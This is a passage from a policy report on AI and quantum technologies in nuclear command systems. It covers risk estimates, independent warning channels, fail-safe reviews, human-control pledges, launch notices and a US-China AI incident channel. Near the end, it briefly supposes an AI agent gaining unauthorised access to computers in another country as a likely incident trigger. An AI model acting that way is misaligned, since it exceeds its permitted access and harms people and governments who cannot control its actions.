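The survey can be compared with the 2013 estimate by Barrett and colleagues because it used their definition of an inadvertent detonation. Spread over about five and a half years, the survey's median is roughly 0.2% a year for experts and 0.02% for superforecasters. The 2013 median of 0.9% a year is about four times the experts' figure and fifty times the superforecasters', even though it covers only two countries and the survey covered all of them. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting nuclear war, so their lower estimate deserves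 some extra weight but is not decisive.

Both groups also said they would triple their forecast of a catastrophe by 2045 if they knew an inadvertent detonation would occur by 2030. The median respondent would not change the forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect. That is evidence against the worry that quantum sensors will upset the nuclear balance, but it is only opinion. Williams and colleagues also asked about the level of risk by 2045, not about how governments would behave in a particular crisis.

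Older surveys gave higher figures. In 2005, 79 specialists gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack occurred, but this is only weak evidence that the estimate was too high, because an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen. Forecasters of rare disasters can nearly always defend their estimates this way.

### Are the numbers worth having?

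In a 2025 policy brief, the European Leadership Network calls probabilistic risk analysis "ill-suited for modelling nuclear brinkmanship". Historical cases are few, and specialists disagree about how to classify them and even whether some false alarms count as crises. The brief says statistical models also cannot adequately capture how leaders under pressure may cling to a hostile image of the enemy or go along with their advisers. It proposes digital twins, continuously updated virtual models of a command system, as a better tool. Digital twins would face much of the same difficulty, because modellers would still need a rule for when a simulated leader decides to fire.

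The complaint about history is well founded. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) set out 14 ways a nuclear war could start and collected 60 incidents that might have threatened one. They gave no probability because doing so would have required "considerable guesswork". Two of them had worked on the 2013 estimate. Much of the difficulty was in judging how near each incident came to war. In one account of the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo and another officer talked him out of it, while in another account the submarine was never close to firing. Which account an analyst accepts could considerably change the estimated risk from near misses in 1962.

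The brief's other point, that one misjudgement can be catastrophic, is a weaker objection to probabilistic analysis. Engineers use this kind of analysis for nuclear reactors because an accident could be so destructive. But they have failure records for pumps and valves, and there is no comparable record of presidents' misjudgements.

One good practical argument for numerical estimates is that verbal ones are easily misunderstood. Williams and colleagues recall that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took that to mean the odds were favourable. A warning officer who reports "medium" confidence may cause the same misunderstanding in far less time. Hellman adds in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that tracing the possible sequences of events can reveal paths to nuclear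 use that analysts would otherwise miss, which is useful even if nobody trusts the overall probability.

The American government seems to have made little use of this work. A RAND report found no method that the United States consistently uses to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. In 2024 the National Academies described a newer tool at US Strategic Command, whose analysts update their assessment of each nuclear-armed adversary every day. The tool is qualitative. It excludes AI, cyber operations, space, and inadvertent or accidental launch, so it leaves out nearly every link in the chain from a faulty device to a nuclear crisis.

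A more ambitious defence is that a model can rank safeguards correctly even when its totals are worthless. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that relative results may be more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones. Arithmetic supports this when the model is a simple product, because halving one link's probability always lowers the total more than cutting another's by a fifth, whatever the remaining values are.

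The 2013 fault tree seems to support this. Barrett and colleagues compared two safeguards. One moves missile submarines far from the other country's coast to lengthen warning times. The other lowers each country's alert level half the time, at moments its rival cannot detect.

| Safeguard, adopted by both countries | Launch possible in calm or crisis | Launch possible only in crisis |
|---|---|---|
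| None | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Submarines move away | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Lower alert half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Moving the submarines results in a lower modelled risk than taking forces off alert half the time in both columns, although the starting risks differ by a factor of three. But this order depends on how long forces are off alert. Pavel Podvig, who suggested the lower alert levels, wanted forces off alert most of the time. The modelled risk falls roughly in proportion to the time off alert, so at 90% the risk in the first column would drop to about 0.0009, well below the figure for moving submarines.

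The second column is even more doubtful. Barrett and colleagues assumed that forces would be on low alert as often in crises as in calm times, but governments would probably restore full alert when a crisis began. If they did, and if leaders would launch only in a crisis, as that column assumes, lowering alert levels part of the time would prevent nothing.

The invented chain gives a similar result. Suppose the reviewer can fund either a better second channel, which misses half as many independent errors, or training that cuts operators' acceptance of false alarms by a fifth. If the channels are fully independent, the better channel reduces the risk by 50% and the training by 20%. If one fault in ten fools both channels, the better channel reduces the risk by only 4%, while the training still reduces it by 20%. Training becomes the better choice once more than about one fault in 70 fools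 both channels, and a reviewer may well be unable to tell whether the true share is above or below that.

Rankings can fail more fundamentally when a measure affects a risk the model leaves out. The chain counts only false alarms, so a rule telling officers to ignore every warning would rank highest. The 2013 tree leaves out deliberate attack, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that if one country believed its rival's submarines had moved away, the rival could exploit that belief. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* warns that analysts often do not know whether a proposed measure, such as reducing arsenals, would raise or lower overall risk.

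In the 2024 survey, the median expert expected a crisis communications network to cut the risk of catastrophe by 25% and fail-safe reviews to cut it by 20%. The superforecasters, who put the starting risk at a fifth of the experts' estimate, said 15% and 10%. It is some help that both groups ranked the network first despite disagreeing about the total risk, but the differences between the two measures are small and both groups may have relied on the same published arguments.

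A reviewer should therefore recalculate a ranking across the whole plausible range of each input and use it only where the order holds. If the order changes, the input that changes it is the one to measure next. When ranking the better channel against the training, that input is the share of faults that fool both channels, which engineers can begin to estimate by feeding errors into a copy of the system.

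## Choosing measures within one state's system

A government can adopt many safeguards without negotiating with anyone. The earliest safeguards stop a wrong output before it reaches a person, and the last limit what a false warning can do if everyone believes it. Most safeguards can decay unnoticed, so the reviewer should decide in advance what the failure of each would look like.

### Excluding a component from a function

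A rule might let a language model summarise maintenance reports but bar it from writing anything that a warning officer reads. This breaks the link between the device and the operator, and nobody has to estimate how often the model is wrong. The American defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2025 takes a similar approach in principle. Hays quotes it as saying that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The law mentions the working of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders and the human actions that carry out an order, but not warning software, where a false alarm would start. It is also a statement of policy and does not itself ban any component.

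Excluding a component means losing its benefits, such as the time that the Space Force's track-sorting program could save operators. Excluding it from one function usually loses less than excluding it from the whole system. For example, the program could sort tracks but be unable to delete them.

A ban on a component's output can fail unnoticed when that output arrives in someone else's report. To test for this during an exercise, the reviewer can plant a harmless but distinctive phrase in the language model's output and check whether it appears in a warning briefing. Someone must also have the authority to remove a component everywhere it is used. Hays writes that too many responsibilities for American NC3 remain divided among several organisations.

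### Testing within defined uses

The European Leadership Network wants states to use new technologies in NC3 only in applications where they have tested them thoroughly. This rule protects very little if "missile warning" counts as one application. Approval for a missile classifier might instead cover two named satellites, a list of missile types and at most 50 simultaneous tracks. The software would warn the operator whenever its input fell outside these limits. Adding a satellite or retraining the classifier would suspend the approval until testers had repeated their work.

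Before approval, the program can run on live data for a year alongside the existing process, without showing the crew its results. Engineers compare those results with the crew's decisions. This exposes faults that a simulator's designers did not anticipate, and an error during the trial harms nobody. The trial also delays the benefits by a year, which a government worried about a rival may not accept.

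Another drawback of narrow limits is that a large attack with unfamiliar missiles would probably exceed them, so the program would stop giving advice when the crew was busiest. That is still better than giving a high-confidence score that no testing supports, provided the crew can manage alone. Engineers should also count the inputs that fall outside the limits. If the count does not change after a new satellite enters service, the check may be broken.

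### Independent warning channels

Warning channels that share neither data nor software give the operator a real chance of catching an error. Designers must also decide how many channels must agree before an alarm counts. Suppose each channel misses 1% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000, and the errors are all independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarm in a given hour | Real attacks missed |
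|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Either of two | 2 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 1 in 100 million | 2% |
| Any two of three | 3 in 100 million | 0.03% |

With two channels, the designer has to accept more false alarms or more missed attacks than with one. A third channel allows a rule that reduces both, but it needs its own sensors, software and staff.

Independence is hard to achieve, even when different people write the software. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. Most versions failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than if their errors had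 been independent, partly because some inputs were hard for all the programmers to handle.

Two AI models trained on the same data share the gaps and errors in those data, as well as a specification. If the data include no examples of low sunlight on a certain kind of cloud, neither model learns what it looks like. If an analyst labelled fifty gas flares as missiles, both models learn the mistake. Because both are trained to fit the same examples, they tend to draw the line between missiles and other heat sources in similar places, even if their internal designs differ. An input that an enemy designs to fool one model will often fool the other.

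Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 language models made the same errors. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when the models came from different companies. A missile classifier is a different kind of program, so the percentage does not apply to it, but two classifiers would still share any gaps common to their training data. Agreement between them is therefore weak confirmation, while disagreement is more useful because it shows that at least one is wrong.

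A classifier is better paired with a program that works differently, such as one that applies hand-written physical rules. It could check whether an object accelerates upwards and then coasts under gravity, a test that reflections fixed to a cloud would fail. The reviewer should then look for anything the two channels still share, including clocks, power supplies, maps and ground stations. If both take their time from GPS, an error like the one in January 2016 could affect both. If the channels have not disagreed once in a year, they probably share something the reviewer has missed.

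### Manual fallback

The European Leadership Network also asks for systems running in parallel, procedures for manual intervention and backup lines for critical alerts. These fallbacks give the crew another way to work when a device fails, though they do not prevent the failure. They also make an officer more willing to switch off a suspect program.

The main cost of maintaining a fallback is staff. The Space Force's 6,500 tracks a month come to about nine an hour, and a program that removed four-fifths of the false ones would leave fewer than two an hour. Commanders would be tempted to shrink the crew accordingly. If the program then failed, each remaining person would have about five times the work, and there would be too few people for the fallback to work well.

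Testers can switch off the program on a training system without notice and time how long the crew takes to produce its first correct report. If that time grows from one quarter to the next, the crew's ability to work without the program is declining.

### Post-quantum migration with tested rollback

A state should start migrating to post-quantum cryptography early, because a rival may already be recording messages to decrypt later. If the new software rejects genuine messages, engineers can limit the damage by returning to the previous version, using a procedure they have already tested.

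They would convert one communications route at a time and send practice orders over it for several months, counting how many are rejected. They would also switch back at least once to prove they can do it within a fixed time.

Keeping the old encryption as a fallback can also help an attacker. In 2015 researchers described two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, on web servers that still accepted deliberately weak encryption from the 1990s. An attacker between two computers could trick them into using it. A nuclear network should therefore never switch to an older method just because it receives a message requesting the change. Switching should require two people acting by hand at each end, and engineers should remove the old method once they trust the new one.

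Running both versions for years costs money and adds software that can fail. Rejected messages appear in the logs, but decryption by a rival leaves no trace and a successful forgery looks genuine. An absence of rejected messages in the logs therefore does not prove that the migration has worked.

### Showing uncertainty

Better displays can lower the chance that an operator accepts a false alarm, without making real warnings harder to believe. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had students decide whether to salt roads before a possible freeze. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a forecast temperature, and they lost less trust in the forecasts after errors. The students had no half-hour deadline, so the benefit in a warning centre could be smaller.

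A warning display should separate measured data from inferred data and show, beside a score such as 94%, how often past tracks with that score were missiles. An officer who reads that three of the last 200 were missiles will be much harder to mislead.

The order in which officers see information also matters. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they followed an AI's advice, including having them make their own decision first. These reduced reliance on bad advice, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. A warning officer could record a first impression of the raw image before the score appears, which would add perhaps ten seconds. Trainers can check the display by showing crews similar scenes with different scores and records. If their ratings never change, the officers are ignoring the uncertainty.

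### Exercises with planted errors

People tend to miss things they rarely see. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In a warning centre, a convincing false alarm would be far rarer than one in a hundred, and a real attack rarer still.

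Trainers can plant errors in exercises to make crews more familiar with the program's mistakes. These should include simulated attacks that the program wrongly rejects as well as false alarms that it accepts, or crews could score well by doubting everything. Airports insert fake weapons into screeners' live X-ray images, but a warning centre needs a separate replica of its system for this, because in 1979 a training scenario entered NORAD's live system and was mistaken for a Soviet attack. The main requirements are the replica and the crew's time.

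A crew that catches all 30 planted errors in a test could still be missing up to one in ten errors, by the 3/*n* rule for tests with no misses. If crews do well on planted errors in drills but poorly on errors that arise on their own, the planted ones are too easy to recognise.

### A right to delay

Giving an officer the right to pause an automatic step for a minute can prevent a false alarm from causing an alert that a rival sees. In June 1980 a Pacific Command aircraft took off after NORAD had judged the warning false, and an officer with this right could have kept it on the ground. The officer would need a written promise not to be punished for a delay in good faith, even if the attack proved real.

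A one-minute delay takes up a tenth of the flight time of a missile that arrives in ten minutes. The delay should therefore apply to steps a rival can observe, such as take-off, but not to telephone calls or engine starts. If no officers use the right to delay in several hundred drills with planted errors, they probably do not believe the promise made to them.

### Practice without the automated system

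Regular practice maintains the skills that a manual fallback requires. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after its analysis found an increase in manual handling errors. A warning crew could spend one training shift in ten reading recorded infrared images unaided, and a submarine navigator could practice plotting positions without the quantum sensor.

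Practicing without the software leaves less time for training on the newer equipment. Commanders also need to measure unaided skill before the software arrives. Without that baseline, nobody can tell later whether a poor score reflects lost skill or a task that people always found hard.

### The launch-under-attack debate

If a false warning gets past all these safeguards, the last protection within the state is a policy of waiting. Under this policy, war plans and exercises no longer assume that the president will launch under attack, before the first explosion, though the state can keep the technical ability to do so. The Obama administration partly adopted this approach in 2013, when it told the Pentagon to reduce the option's role in planning but kept the capability.

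The first Trump administration argued against taking land-based missiles off alert in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of nuclear policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that the 2018 review was sufficient and that he planned no new one. A new review would have been the usual occasion to reconsider whether to keep the missiles on alert.

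**The case for removing reliance.** Waiting instead of firing on a warning protects against every kind of false warning, including those caused by faults that no reviewer has listed. If a cloud, a chip or a classifier caused the warning, no warheads arrive and the president has lost nothing by waiting. If the attack is real, the United States could lose some 400 land-based missiles, which normally carry one warhead each. Its submarines carry more than twice as many warheads, and several hundred of those are usually at sea. Firing early therefore gains little in a real attack and would start a nuclear war if the alarm were false.

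Waiting also reduces the harm from a missed attack, because retaliation no longer depends on a timely warning. Most other measures lower one of these risks but raise the other.

**The case for keeping the option.** Deterrence depends on what an attacker expects. An enemy planner who is sure that the missiles will stay in their silos can try to destroy them, perhaps with two warheads for each of the 450 silos. If the missiles might launch first, the planner has to consider that those 900 warheads could hit empty silos. The option to launch before the warheads arrive would also be useful if better sensors exposed the submarines or an attack cut their communications. Crews need to keep practising for it because they could not recover the skill in a week.

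Waiting also depends on a president, or a lawful successor, surviving with a working link to the forces. An order sent before the first explosion travels over an undamaged network. Supporters of the option can add that a rival cannot verify a promise to wait, so the promise may not reduce the rival's fear.

For a country with America's submarines, removing reliance looks like the better choice. An enemy planner could not safely assume that a president would follow a plan to wait, so much of the deterrent effect would remain as long as the missiles could still fire. The worry about whether communications would survive an attack is harder to answer, and it is a good reason to fund more durable command posts and links before changing the plans.

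The balance differs in other states. China has built hundreds of new silos, and the Pentagon reports that China is moving towards launching on warning. China has fewer missile submarines than the United States, so it would risk more by waiting. Britain has no silos, so it has little reason to fire early.

Exercises would show whether a policy of waiting was followed in practice. If Strategic Command's drills still require a launch decision within the first 15 minutes, the state still relies on deciding quickly, regardless of its published policy.

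### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent review of safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. It can cover all the measures above, and its reviewers are not assessing equipment they bought themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, has campaigned for such reviews since 2020. Its fact sheet *The Fail-Safe Review* describes how Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick in the early 1990s to chair an independent committee on American nuclear command.

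The committee had three working groups, on security, technology and risk reduction. Five study groups also contributed, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's Korean-language summary, *핵무기 페일 세이프 및 위험감소 연방자문위원회 1992년 최종 보고서 요약* (2026). They covered policy and requirements, weapon systems, the command system, ways to destroy a weapon remotely, and control devices. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, counts more than 50 steps that resulted from this work. The government has published only a redacted version of the final report, and much of the review is still secret.

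In the defense law for fiscal year 2022, Congress told the defense secretary to provide for a second, independent review "in a manner similar to" Kirkpatrick's. It was to cover the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3, and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the review finished in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. The findings do not appear to be public, nor does any account of whether the reviewers tested an AI component. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how good the review was or whether anyone has acted on it.

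No other nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have completed one. In Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Failsafe Reviews*, Syed Ali Zia Jaffery, a Pakistani analyst, calls the United States the only country to have voluntarily conducted two. In April 2025, the European Leadership Network's policy brief on digital twins said that Russia, China, France and Britain had yet to follow. There has been some interest:

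- **France:** The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *European Leadership Network–France Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) records a meeting in Paris in October 2024 that dealt only with this subject. Officials attended from the prime minister's office, the armed forces and foreign ministries, and the gendarmerie unit responsible for nuclear weapons security.
- **Britain:** Experts or officials have attended workshops. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, proposes that Britain and France advance such reviews both separately and together.
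- **China:** Experts or officials have attended workshops, and Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* lists the Grandview Institution, a Chinese research organisation, as a co-author of a 2026 statement of support.
- **India and Pakistan:** Experts or officials have attended workshops.
- **Russia, Israel and North Korea:** None is on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's list of workshop countries, although Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, has joined a call for reviews in all nuclear-weapon states.

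Attending a workshop commits a government to nothing. On the other hand, a government could carry out a review and tell nobody.

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every nuclear-armed state to carry out reviews that take account of AI. Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the organization, argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that keeping humans in control is not enough if they depend on AI assessments, or if AI has shortened decision time so much that they need it to keep up. She wants governments to understand where and how they use AI, and what weaknesses it brings, across intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and the wider information environment as well as command and control.

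Williams also questions three assumptions that may have guided earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that adequate testing is possible. Her warning is sound, but reviewers need tests they can carry out. They could repeat the acceptance tests after every software update and count how often officers in exercises overrule a wrong output. For each component, they could record the highest error rate its tests could have missed and the conditions no test covered. A review panel would need both model developers and nuclear operators because, as Williams notes, the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

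The timing of reviews also has to change. The two American reviews ended 32 years apart, but developers now replace AI models several times a year. A full review every few years would be more useful if a new model or sensor also triggered a smaller one.

### A short checklist for malfunction

The European Leadership Network's self-assessment framework divides malfunction into five parts. Many of its questions are about how a state does something, and an official can answer them by describing good intentions. The version below requires evidence instead.

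| Question | Evidence that would count as a satisfactory answer |
|---|---|
| Does the state regularly assess each AI or quantum component? | A dated inventory that gives each component's measured error rate, the upper bound on that rate and the date of the last test |
| Did the tests cover this exact use? | Written limits on use, results on data the developers never saw, and a live trial beside the old method |
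| Do fail-safe reviews recur, and does anyone act on them? | Two successive reviews, the second of which records what happened to each recommendation in the first |
| Would the backup work? | Results of unannounced switch-offs, and a diagram of the data, software, clocks and power that the main system and its backup share |
| Can the state refuse an unreliable component? | A named official with that power, and a case in which somebody used it |

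The last question departs furthest from the network's original, which asks how effectively the state has communicated its commitment to reliable technology. A state could answer that well through good publicity, without showing that the technology works. If no component has failed the approval process in ten years, the suppliers may be excellent, but the process is more likely too lenient.

Paperwork can also be wrong, so the reviewer should choose one component at random and repeat its test.

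### The digital-twin prototype

The European Leadership Network hopes digital twins, the continuously updated models it prefers to probabilistic risk analysis, will reveal weaknesses in nuclear decision-making. The AI and Cyber Futures Institute at Charles Sturt University in Australia built an early prototype, which the network tested with experts between October 2024 and February 2025.

The prototype replicated some aspects of high-level nuclear decision-making. It included offensive cyber operations, AI and deepfakes, but no quantum technology. The European Leadership Network's *ELN workshop report* (2024) describes a two-day session that October in which experts tried the prototype and another tool from the software company Adarga, then gave feedback. The network wanted, among other things, to learn whether its own framework of safeguards reduced risk in simulated crises.

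The published results do not answer that question. The policy brief says that large-scale digital twins "could provide data" to help leaders handle crises and find weaknesses in NC3, but it calls these findings preliminary. It does not report how many runs were done, how crises with and without the safeguards compared, or how often the tool found faults that experts had missed. The workshop report says that the session reaffirmed the risks in the framework and supported its measures. This shows that participants found the framework reasonable but is weak evidence that the measures work.

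The brief also suggests recreating the 1983 Soviet false alarm and changing one variable at a time. But it attributes that alarm to misread radar, when the error came from satellites. A digital twin built on that account would test safeguards on the wrong sensor, and its output could still look convincing.

A government could also use a twin to plan a war. The brief warns that states might run simulations with biased assumptions about an enemy and use the results to justify striking first. Rivals might suspect this even if it were untrue. The workshop's participants praised the tools' potential for "strategic planning", but a program that helps a leader avoid escalation can, with a different goal, help a planner look for an advantage. In the Soviet VRYAN program, a computer produced analysis that reflected its designers' own fears.

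The brief proposes transparency, verification, international oversight and strong cybersecurity. It also says that running a twin offline could help protect it from intruders. But doing so would cut off the live data that, according to the brief, is the twin's main advantage over an ordinary simulation.

A digital twin is much easier to justify for the technical parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) than for the leader's decision. Engineers could model how long messages take, what happens when a link fails, or whether larger post-quantum signatures overload a slow radio channel, and compare the predictions with measurements. They should record the predictions before each exercise so that mistakes are easy to see. A model of the leader's decision is better used as a training scenario that displays no probability of war and contains no real war plans.

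## Choosing measures between states

Safeguards inside one state will not catch every error, so the reviewer also looks for ways to keep a rival from misreading the errors they miss. Governments can promise that humans will decide on nuclear use, explain alarming actions to each other, and agree not to attack warning equipment. Several such measures already exist, but some are nearly impossible for a rival to verify.

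### Promises of human control

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's account covers this in one sentence and does not define control or provide a way to check it. Donald Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen two years later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that they agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, reporting that Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

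Britain and France joined the American human-in-the-loop pledge in 2022. The pledge is broader than the Lima sentence because it also covers actions critical to informing a leader's decision. It may no longer be American policy, since the Pentagon's policy chief now relies on the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which predates the pledge. India told the United Nations in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The positions of Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are less clear.

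American law adds little, since the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2025 supports human control over carrying out a launch order only as a statement of policy. In 2023 members of both parties proposed a stricter bill, which would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass the bill before its term ended in January 2025.

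In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution, while China, India and Pakistan did not.

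Britain, France and the United States had already promised human control, so they probably objected to something else in the text. They may have found it too broad, since it covers whole systems and not just a list of critical actions. Read strictly, it might forbid a program from rerouting a message around a broken link without human approval. They may also have objected to the reference to eliminating nuclear weapons. Like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, the text does not bind states.

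The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). It was a chance to produce a text that five nuclear powers accepted. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 also ended without consensus, so treaty members still have no agreed conclusions on AI in nuclear command.

A government could keep its promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons and still act on a false AI assessment. In the earlier example of six false missile tracks, the program misleads everyone involved, but people make every decision, so the Lima statement is not violated. Such a promise is worth having because it rules out a launch with no person between the machine's output and the weapon, but most of the faults in this review would reach a leader through other people. The head of US Strategic Command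 said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Daryl Kimball, the association's director, writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders under pressure may choose from a menu of options written by an algorithm.

### Checking a limit on AI

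A more precise promise would still be hard to verify. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year and count the warheads on a chosen missile. Software is much harder to inspect because its owner can replace it minutes after the inspectors leave. An inspector who could study a missile classifier closely would also learn how to deceive it, so no government is likely to allow such access.

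The parties would also have to agree on what they were limiting. Su and colleagues report that in China "NC3" refers mainly to software and applications for command and control, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and managing forces. Washington and Beijing could therefore agree to the same text on NC3 but apply it to different systems.

Partial checks are possible. A state could compute a digital fingerprint of its warning software and give it to a rival each year. After an incident, a third party that both sides trust could examine the program and confirm that it matched the fingerprint. A match would show that the state had not rewritten the program after the incident, but it would not show that the warning centre had been running that program or that the program worked.

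Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A state can test a firebreak in its own system, but its rival would have to take the result on trust. Talks could still help, because engineers can copy a good safeguard without verifying anyone else's. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, publicly described the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

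### Launch notices and hotlines

Missile tests would be far more alarming if governments did not announce them. Several agreements require or encourage notice:

| Agreement | Who accepts it | Notice | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 launch agreement | United States and Russia | At least 24 hours before launching a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile | Shorter-range and cruise missiles |
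| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | More than 140 states, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India | Before ballistic missile and space launches | Voluntary, and China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not joined |
| 2005 flight-test agreement | India and Pakistan | At least three days before a ballistic missile test | Cruise missiles |
| 2009 launch agreement | China and Russia | Before certain ballistic missile and space launches | No similar agreement between China and the United States |

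Advance notice of a launch keeps a rival that detects it from fearing an attack. A state with warning satellites can easily check compliance by comparing the launches it detects with the notices it has received. But states cannot give notice of an accidental launch, such as India's firing of a BrahMos missile into Pakistan in 2022. Even a planned test of that missile would have fallen outside the 2005 agreement because it was a cruise missile. Notices can also fail to reach the people who need them, as in 1995, when Norway's notice of a rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crews. States should test the whole route by sending practice notices and asking the officers at the screens what they received.

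A 1971 US–Soviet agreement is closer to what states would need after a false AI warning. Each side must notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no end date. The sender does not have to know the cause, so it could send a notice while engineers were still looking for the fault. But each side judges for itself what could create a risk of war, so a rival would struggle to prove a violation. In November 1979, days after newspapers reported NORAD's false alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to President Carter about the danger. His complaint suggests that Moscow had not received a satisfactory explanation.

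Leaders can use a hotline to explain events after they happen. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was working by the end of August. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to investigate the attack. He thus explained a sudden, visible movement of forces before the Soviet Union could act on it. The Soviet Union did not respond militarily, although its leaders had other reasons to stay out.

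The original hotline carried text, which gave translators time and left a record. It encrypted messages with single-use random keys that each government delivered through its embassy in the other's capital. Shor's algorithm would not help an attacker break this encryption. A modern line could also use couriered secret keys to authenticate messages, which would prevent anyone from impersonating a president with a deepfake. Authentication would confirm who sent a message, but not whether its contents were true.

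Hotlines often fail because someone chooses not to use them. India did not use its military hotline with Pakistan in 2022. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular technical tests confirm only that the equipment works, and a frightened or angry leader may still not use it.

Officers from both sides could also watch for false alarms together. Around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers monitored shared warning data at a centre in Colorado, in case the date change caused computer faults. In June 2000 the two governments agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow but never opened it.

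### The US–China AI channel

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council used "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both versions of the announcement, neither of which defines an incident.

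The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December, the two sides had agreed to build the channel, but there was no public sign that it was working.

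In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, expects the channel to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

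Such a channel might suit a runaway agent better than a false missile warning. A warning officer who sees six missile tracks does not know that a classifier produced them in error. If her government is required to report only AI incidents, it may wait for a diagnosis, which could take days. In the June 1980 case, engineers still disagreed about the faulty chip months later. A threshold based on visible actions would work faster. A government would report any unplanned bomber alert or missile dispersal within minutes, say that it was checking a warning, and explain the cause later.

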